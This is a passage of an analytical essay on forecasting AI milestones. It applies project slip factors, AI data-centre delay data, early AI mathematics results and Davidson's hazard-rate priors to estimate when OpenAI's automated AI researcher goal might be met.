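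The remedy is to keep counting from the first announcement and compare every later date with the original plan. Suppose the leader first promised the technology within two years and now, four years later, promises it within two years for the third time. The new target is six years after the first announcement, or three times the planned duration. Since the leader no longer expects to succeed sooner, the forecaster can treat 3.0 as the minimum slip factor and use the last row of the table. The median date is then six months after the new target with the lognormal curve and about two and a half years after it with the fat tail.

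Restarting the count is also a mistake when the date hasn't changed, because repeating a date isn't evidence of progress that could justify an earlier forecast. If a reader used OpenAI's September 2026 statement instead of the original, the interval to March 2028 would shrink from 29 months to 19. With a factor of 1.6, the corrected date would move six months earlier, from September 2029 to March 2029. If OpenAI repeated the goal in February 2028, the expected delay would shrink to a few weeks.

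Hassabis's forecasts show that counting from the first statement can also correct an impression of speed. Press reports in October 2026 stressed that he had moved AGI closer, and compared with June he had. McDowell (2026) covers his conversation that month at Stanford, where he gave a range of three to five years according to 澎湃新闻. But he had given Kantrowitz the same range in early 2025:

| Statement | Forecast for AGI | Implied dates |
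|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 3–5 years | Early 2028 to early 2030 |
| Later in 2025 | "Maybe 50% chance" in the next 5–10 years | 2030 to 2035 |
| April 2026 | Very good chance within 5 years | By April 2031 |
| June 2026 | 3–5 years | Mid-2029 to mid-2031 |
| October 2026 | 2–3 years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

His forecast moved later, then returned to roughly where it started. The middle of the range was early 2029 in the first statement and spring 2029 in the latest. Only the second statement, from *Demis Hassabis on the future of work in the age of AI*, gives explicit odds of 50%, so some of the movement may come from how he answered each question rather than from a change of mind.

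In that interview Hassabis also agreed that DeepMind, founded in 2010, was "dead on track" with a 20-year mission. That plan would be a safe earlier baseline only if a dated record from the time confirmed it, because people tend to remember old plans in a way that fits what happened later, which can make them look more accurate than they were.

Amodei's dates have moved only a little. In February 2025, he predicted 2026 or 2027, at most 35 months away. His statement of about June 2026, if its condition holds, puts the latest date at mid-2028, 40 months after the first prediction. The time from the first prediction to the latest date has therefore grown by about 15% so far. The first prediction still has a year left, so it is too early to count it as wrong.

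### Margins already in the date

Some speakers add time before announcing a date because they know that projects run late. Correcting that date with the full slip factor counts the same delay twice.

Suppose a company's engineers expect a project to take 24 months, and its chief executive adds 20% for delays and announces a date 29 months away. If such projects typically take 1.2 times as long as the engineers expect (a slip factor of 1.2), the announced date is already right. A reader who multiplies the 29 months by 1.2 counts the delay twice and gets 35 months, which is six too many. When a speaker has already multiplied the original estimate by some number, the reader should divide the slip factor by that number before applying it. With a slip factor of 1.6 and a margin of 20%, the reader would multiply the announced time by 1.6 / 1.2, or about 1.33.

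The same problem arises with official cost uplifts. The consultants behind the Department for Transport figures removed reserves from the original cost estimates before calculating overruns, so their uplifts apply only to estimates without reserves. The department's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* warns that a 20% uplift doesn't mean the full forecasts, with reserves, were 20% too low. Rail estimates that already included uplifts and reserves rose by only 7% on average as planning advanced.

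The consultants did not describe removing spare time from the schedules, so the plans behind the 20% median probably already include an ordinary amount of it. Only a plan with an unusually large amount of spare time therefore calls for a lower slip factor.

Outsiders seldom know how much margin a date includes, but there are some clues. A speaker who gives odds, or says that the team expects to finish before the public date, has probably allowed for delay. Altman warned that OpenAI might totally fail, but that warning adds no time to the plan. The best evidence is the speaker's own record. If their last ten dates were right on average, a new one needs no correction, even if other people in the same field are usually late.

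## Whether project data apply to open-ended research

A slip factor is useful only if the builders know what they are building, have a route to it that works, and can list most of the remaining tasks. A railway company meets these conditions when it approves construction. Its engineers may be wrong about the ground or the price of steel, but nobody doubts that railways are possible. OpenAI was in a much weaker position when it set its goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, because nobody could be certain that its methods would be enough.

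The most important question is whether the research approach will work at all, because anyone who applies a slip factor to a research goal assumes the research will succeed and estimates only the date.

### Arguments on both sides

Project data might still apply to AI, because AI companies compete for investors, customers and staff, which gives their leaders the same reasons as contractors to announce early dates. AI research also depends on chips, electricity and buildings, which can all be delayed. Space programs ran later when they began with less mature technology, so research might run later still. On this view, a slip factor from construction is too low for AI but can serve as a minimum.

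The opposing argument is that research can also finish early. A proof or a better training method can turn up at any time, whereas a ten-year railway will not open after three years, because its builders have to do most tasks in a fixed order and each takes a minimum time. A research approach may also fail entirely, and a company can redefine its goal as it learns because the scope is not fixed.

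Research groups can also try many routes at once, and only one has to succeed. If five teams each have an independent 30% chance of success within three years, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. But AI teams copy one another's methods and tend to fail for the same reasons, so having several teams raises the chance of success by less than this.

Each side makes a testable prediction. If the ordinary causes of delay also apply to AI, its data centres should run late, as other buildings do. If research is different, some AI results should arrive well before forecasters expected them.

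### Delays at AI data centres

Sightline Climate, a firm that tracks energy projects, followed 110 data centres due to open in 2025. According to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026), 26% ran late and 10% quietly revised their target dates. At most 36% therefore missed their original date, compared with about 60% of railways and 70% of roads. The comparison is rough, because the figures don't include how late the projects were or how long a delay had to be to count.

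Sightline expected 2026 to be worse, with 30% to 50% of projects late. Latitude Media reports that developers planned at least 16 gigawatts of new capacity worldwide for the year, nearly three times what they had built in 2025. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that up to 11 gigawatts of it showed no sign of construction in February, although a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build.

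Two other estimates are similar. Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) summarizes a white paper whose lead author, Atif Ansar, also led the study of large dams. Its range is close to Sightline's, so the two may share data. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports an estimate, based on satellite images, that many American sites will miss their 2026 dates by more than three months. The companies deny it.

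Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) strongly dispute such figures in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, checks individual sites using permits and satellite images. Over six months, its forecast of North American capacity for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for data centres that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for those they rent. The firm found more capacity under construction at two companies than Sightline had counted in the whole country.

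Their explanation is that Sightline counts speculative announcements that were never going to produce a data centre in 2026. In June 2025, for example, APR Energy was still looking for a customer when it announced a Texas campus whose first phase was due in early 2026. Another developer announced a five-gigawatt campus with the first part due in 2026, but satellite images have shown no physical progress since.

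This is a good reason not to expect half of the year's real capacity to disappear. But a stable forecast mainly shows that SemiAnalysis, which sells its forecasts, had already discounted the builders' dates, not that the builders met them. Someone who has only an announcement can't easily tell a serious project from a speculative one, so for that reader the reference class should include speculative projects.

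Nobody seems to have published a distribution of slip factors for AI data centres, but a few sites have dates from which to calculate one:

| Project | Counted from | Planned months | Actual or expected months | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, New Jersey, first 25 megawatts | Mar 2025 | 4 | about 7 | about 1.8 |
| Nebius, New Jersey, first 50 megawatts | Mar 2025 | 6 | 10–11 | 1.7–1.8 |
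| Stargate, Texas, third and fourth buildings | Mar 2025 | 12 | more than 15, or 13 at most | more than 1.25, or 1.1 at most |
| Stargate, New Mexico, first operation | Late 2025 | 12 | at least 38 (forecast) | at least 3.2 (provisional) |

The Nebius dates come from Knuhtsen and colleagues, who elsewhere give the planned time for the first 50 megawatts as four months, which would raise that slip factor to between 2.5 and 2.8. They also call the actual 10 to 11 months very fast for the industry. As with some weapon programs, the slip factor was high partly because the plan was ambitious.

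Stargate is the group of giant data centres under construction for OpenAI. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the first two buildings in Texas took 12 months, faster than any others Cleanview had measured. Sources disagree about whether the next two are in use. Cleanview reports that they were still not online in June 2026, three months after their planned date, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated in April that four buildings were already operating, which would make the third and fourth roughly on time.

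The New Mexico site has a more serious problem, because its power depends on gas that only a new pipeline can supply. The site was due to start operating in late 2026, but in March 2026 the state refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. SemiAnalysis now expects first power in 2029. Epoch AI's April report, published before the federal review opened, projected that the whole site would be complete by the end of 2028.

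These cases are not a fair sample, since Knuhtsen and colleagues chose theirs to illustrate delay. But the causes are familiar: suppliers delivered equipment late, installing the cooling took longer than putting up the building, and permits and local opposition held up a pipeline. The prediction that buildings for AI would run late, as other buildings do, seems to hold, though the typical data centre may finish closer to schedule than the typical railway.

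The effect on AI dates is probably modest, because data centres are quick to build. A data centre planned to take 12 to 18 months would finish two to four months late with the median overrun for railways, and seven to 11 months late with the P80 overrun. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, even with these delays. At that pace, if every site were three months late, capacity on any given date would be 19% below plan.

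One company's delay also doesn't have to hold up the whole field. While Stargate's Texas site fell behind, Amazon built a data centre in Indiana for Anthropic that passed one gigawatt in March 2026, according to Cleanview. OpenAI's March 2028 goal can't depend on finishing all of Stargate, because Epoch AI projected that five of Stargate's seven sites would not be complete until late 2028. A shortage of data centres could plausibly delay that goal by months, but a delay of many years would need another cause.

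### Results that came early

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict events in AI, climate technology and other fields. Some were experts and others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 8.6%, and the superforecasters put it at 2.3%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

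The forecasters also underestimated AI on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, the experts had given the four results a probability of 25%, and the superforecasters 10%. Anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would get all four wrong, so the mistakes are not independent.

The same people were too optimistic about industrial technology. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, going by the superforecasters' median, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also stayed more expensive than they had predicted. The forecasters seem to have expected too little from software and too much from physical equipment, which fits the argument that research and construction run late for different reasons. The evidence is weak because there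 were so few questions of each kind.

AI moved from school contests to research problems within a year. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that by April 2026, AI models, with varying amounts of human help, had solved more than half of the research questions in the First Proof test. Yet Scientific American wrote, apparently in early 2026, that AI was "still nowhere near" solving major open problems. Live Science also found some leading mathematicians doubtful about the short term, though most thought AI was improving extremely fast.

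In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns formulas that move every point in space to another point. It holds that if the Jacobian determinant, a measure of local stretching, is the same non-zero number everywhere, no two points end up in the same place. The new formula has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same place (Fortune, 2026). Less than two weeks later, OpenAI announced ten more mathematical advances by an unreleased model, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

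Nobody seems to have published odds on the Jacobian conjecture in advance, but older data give a rough forecast. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, last updated in 2020, records how long conjectures listed on Wikipedia had stayed open. The data fit a half-life of 117 years, so half of the conjectures open at any time would still be open 117 years later. At that rate, a conjecture open in 2020 had about a 3.5% chance of being resolved within six years.

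The resolution of the Jacobian conjecture alone doesn't prove that this rate has risen. Among 100 open conjectures, one would expect three or four resolutions in six years, and it is easy to pick out a single case afterwards. A dozen or so advances within two weeks are more convincing, although many were on smaller problems.

Almost all of these forecasts came from outsiders, who had no product to sell or team to motivate. They show that outsiders can predict AI results for later than they actually arrive, but not that AI companies deliver before their own announced dates. At least one insider was more optimistic. According to Fortune, Christian Szegedy of Google warned of an AI "supermathematician" about five years earlier. Companies can still promise results too early even when outsiders expect them too late, so the olympiad result is not a reason to drop the correction to a company's date.

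The early results undermine the claim that construction data give a minimum delay for AI. They don't show how to forecast research when nobody knows whether the current approach works.

### Forecasting from failed years

One answer is to estimate a *hazard rate*, the chance that something happens in the next year given that it hasn't happened yet. Estimating it doesn't require a plan or a list of tasks. The simplest estimate uses only the number of years people have tried and failed.

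The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the basic rule by asking how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. He assumed that the chance of a sunrise is the same every day but unknown, and that at first all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The chance of a sunrise tomorrow is then (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). For research that has failed in each of the past *N* years, the same rule gives a 1/(*N* + 2) chance of success in the next year.

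In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) applied Laplace's rule to AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. He counted from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, which gave 64 years without AGI by the end of 2020. The rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in 2021 and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

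Davidson thought this was much too high. The same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. He therefore started from a much lower first-year chance, 1/*k*. In his main version, each failed year adds one to the denominator, so after *m* failed years the chance for the next year is 1/(*m* + *k*). Laplace's rule is the case where *k* is 2.

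The chance of success within *n* years follows from the chance of failing *n* times in a row:

(m + k − 1)/(m + k) × (m + k)/(m + k + 1) × … × (m + k + n − 2)/(m + k + n − 1)

Each denominator except the last cancels the next numerator, leaving (*m* + *k* − 1)/(*m* + *k* + *n* − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives

chance of success within n years = n / (m + k + n − 1)

By the end of 2026, the field will have had 70 failed years, at least by a definition of AGI stricter than the one OpenAI's president uses. With Davidson's preferred *k* of 300, the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/(70 + 300 + 10 − 1), or 2.6%. Other starting values give very different results:

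| First-year chance | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 5.3% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.4% | 0.9% |

The 70 failures lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/370, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from 70 years without it. A reader who uses this model to argue that AGI is far off is relying mostly on the choice of *k*.

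Davidson chose *k* by looking at several kinds of past achievement. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, in a median of 75 years. Since such a list leaves out failures, he cautiously assumed a 25% chance of success within a century, which gives a *k* of about 300. Inventions that transformed work and society suggested a first-year chance below 1/130, and Bergal's conjectures suggested about 1/170. He considered all these arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

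Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a common summary of Davidson's work, misstates his first-year chance of success as 4%. The first-year chance is 1/300, and 4% is his result for success by 2036. Putting 4% into the formula gives a 9.6% chance of success in the next ten years instead of 2.6%.

### Counting effort instead of years

A year of AI research in 2026 involves far more people and computing power than a year in 1960, so counting the two years equally seems odd. Davidson also calculated versions in which each 1% increase in total research effort, or in the computing power used to train the largest AI system, counts as one attempt.

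For research effort, he assumed growth of 4.3% a year in a typical field and about 11% in AI. At those rates, one year of AI research makes as much proportional progress as about 2.5 years in a typical field. The 70 failed years therefore count as about 174, and the next ten count as about 25. The formula gives 25/(174 + 300 + 25 − 1), or 5.0%.

Davidson treated five doublings of computing power as worth one doubling of total research effort, partly because of how quickly better algorithms had reduced the computing power needed to recognize images. Each doubling of computing power then counts as 3.3 ordinary years. His figures imply about 59 doublings from 1956 to 2020, or 193 years' worth of attempts.

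Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If the largest training runs have grown at that pace since 2020 and continue to do so, each calendar year counts as about 5.6. The attempts up to the end of 2026 then add up to 227 years' worth, and the next ten years add another 56:

| What counts as an attempt | Ordinary years per calendar year now | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2036 | Davidson's 2021 estimate for 2036 |
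|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 1 | 1.1% | 2.6% | 4% |
| Research effort | 2.5 | 2.1% | 5.0% | 8% |
| Computing power | 5.6 | 4.1% | 9.7% | 15% |

Davidson's estimates are higher mainly because they cover 16 years instead of ten. For his 15%, he also gave some weight to counting only from when computers became roughly as powerful as a brain, reasoning that earlier attempts were bound to fail. The last row of new estimates is the least reliable, because data-centre capacity is only a stand-in for the size of a training run and can't double every seven months indefinitely. Even so, counting computing power almost quadruples the estimated chance for the next ten years.

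### Objections to the hazard rate

The model's most serious weakness is that it ignores how close researchers are to AGI. It would give the same estimate for 2026 even if AI still struggled with arithmetic. Davidson left this evidence out deliberately because he wanted a starting point that could be adjusted using other evidence. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term estimates too high, since AI systems were then far short of AGI. After the results of 2025 and 2026, the omitted evidence now points towards a higher chance than the model gives.

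Bergal's half-life for conjectures describes mathematics done almost entirely by people, and AI has given mathematicians a new way to attack old problems. When tools change, a hazard rate taken from a long history can go out of date within a few months. The sample also has opposing biases, because people may forget old unsolved conjectures, while very hard conjectures are more likely to become famous.

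Others may object that AGI requires several breakthroughs and could not have arrived in 1957, whatever the formula implies. Davidson tested this by requiring two or 100 separate achievements while keeping the total chance over the first century fixed. His calendar-year estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with 100, because the chance moved from the early decades to later ones. The estimate would fall if we knew that several achievements were still missing, but knowing that again requires evidence about how close researchers are.

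The method is also hard to adapt to a particular goal. An automated AI researcher is probably easier to build than a system that can do every cognitive task, but nobody has a good record of past attempts from which to estimate how much easier.

### Combining the two methods

A slip factor assumes that the announced route works, and a hazard rate leaves out the route altogether. A forecaster can combine them by estimating the probability *q* that the route works:

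chance of success by a date = q × F + (1 − q) × H

Here *F* is the share of projects that would have finished by that date, and *H* is the chance given by the hazard rate. Either the company's approach works but runs late as projects do, or it fails and the technology depends on another discovery.

For OpenAI's goal, the end of 2030 is 62 months after the announcement, compared with the planned 29, which corresponds to a slip factor of 2.14. The lognormal curve for railways, which has a median of 1.2, puts 95% of projects below that. Keeping the same spread but raising the median to 1.6 gives 80%, and raising it to 2.4 gives 37%. For *H*, the calendar-year model gives 1.1%. The chance of an automated researcher by the end of 2030 is then:

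| Probability that the route works (*q*) | Median slip factor 1.2 | Median slip factor 1.6 | Median slip factor 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| 30% | 29% | 25% | 12% |
| 50% | 48% | 40% | 19% |
| 70% | 67% | 56% | 26% |
| 90% | 86% | 72% | 33% |

With a slip factor of 1.6, increasing *q* from 10% to 90% raises the chance of success from 9% to 72%. At a *q* of 50%, moving the slip factor from 1.2 to 1.6 changes that chance by only eight percentage points. The chances in the 2.4 column are much lower, but they apply only if the typical AI project runs as late as SpaceX's crew capsule did, and a delay that long would be unusual in any of the large samples.

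The slip factor matters even less for later dates. By the end of 2036, at least 97% of workable projects would have finished under any of the three medians, so the chance of success is close to *q*. The choice of hazard rate also makes little difference by 2030. At a *q* of 50%, replacing 1.1% with the 4.1% from computing power adds 1.5 percentage points to the chance of success. Someone who thinks a rival approach has a good chance of succeeding soon should use a much higher *H*, because the formula otherwise gives every other route only a small chance of early success.

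Past projects offer only a rough guide to *q*. Completion rates range from about 60% for the curriculum teams that Kahneman's colleague remembered to 94% for large NASA projects. All of those teams knew that their product was possible, so *q* should normally be lower for research. However, OpenAI has already built a research intern with similar methods, which is direct evidence that its approach can achieve part of its goal. A *q* of about 30% to 70% seems defensible. With a slip factor of 1.6, that range gives a 25% to 56% chance of completion by the end of 2030.

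A forecaster should also revise *q* if time passes without success:

new q = q × (1 − F) / [q × (1 − F) + (1 − q) × (1 − H)]

Suppose *q* starts at 50% and the median slip factor is 1.6. Only 9% of workable projects would finish by the announced date, so if OpenAI misses its March 2028 date, *q* falls to about 48%. If OpenAI still has no automated researcher at the end of 2030, when 80% of workable projects would have finished, *q* falls to 17%. A missed date is therefore weak evidence that an approach has failed, but several more years without success are strong evidence.
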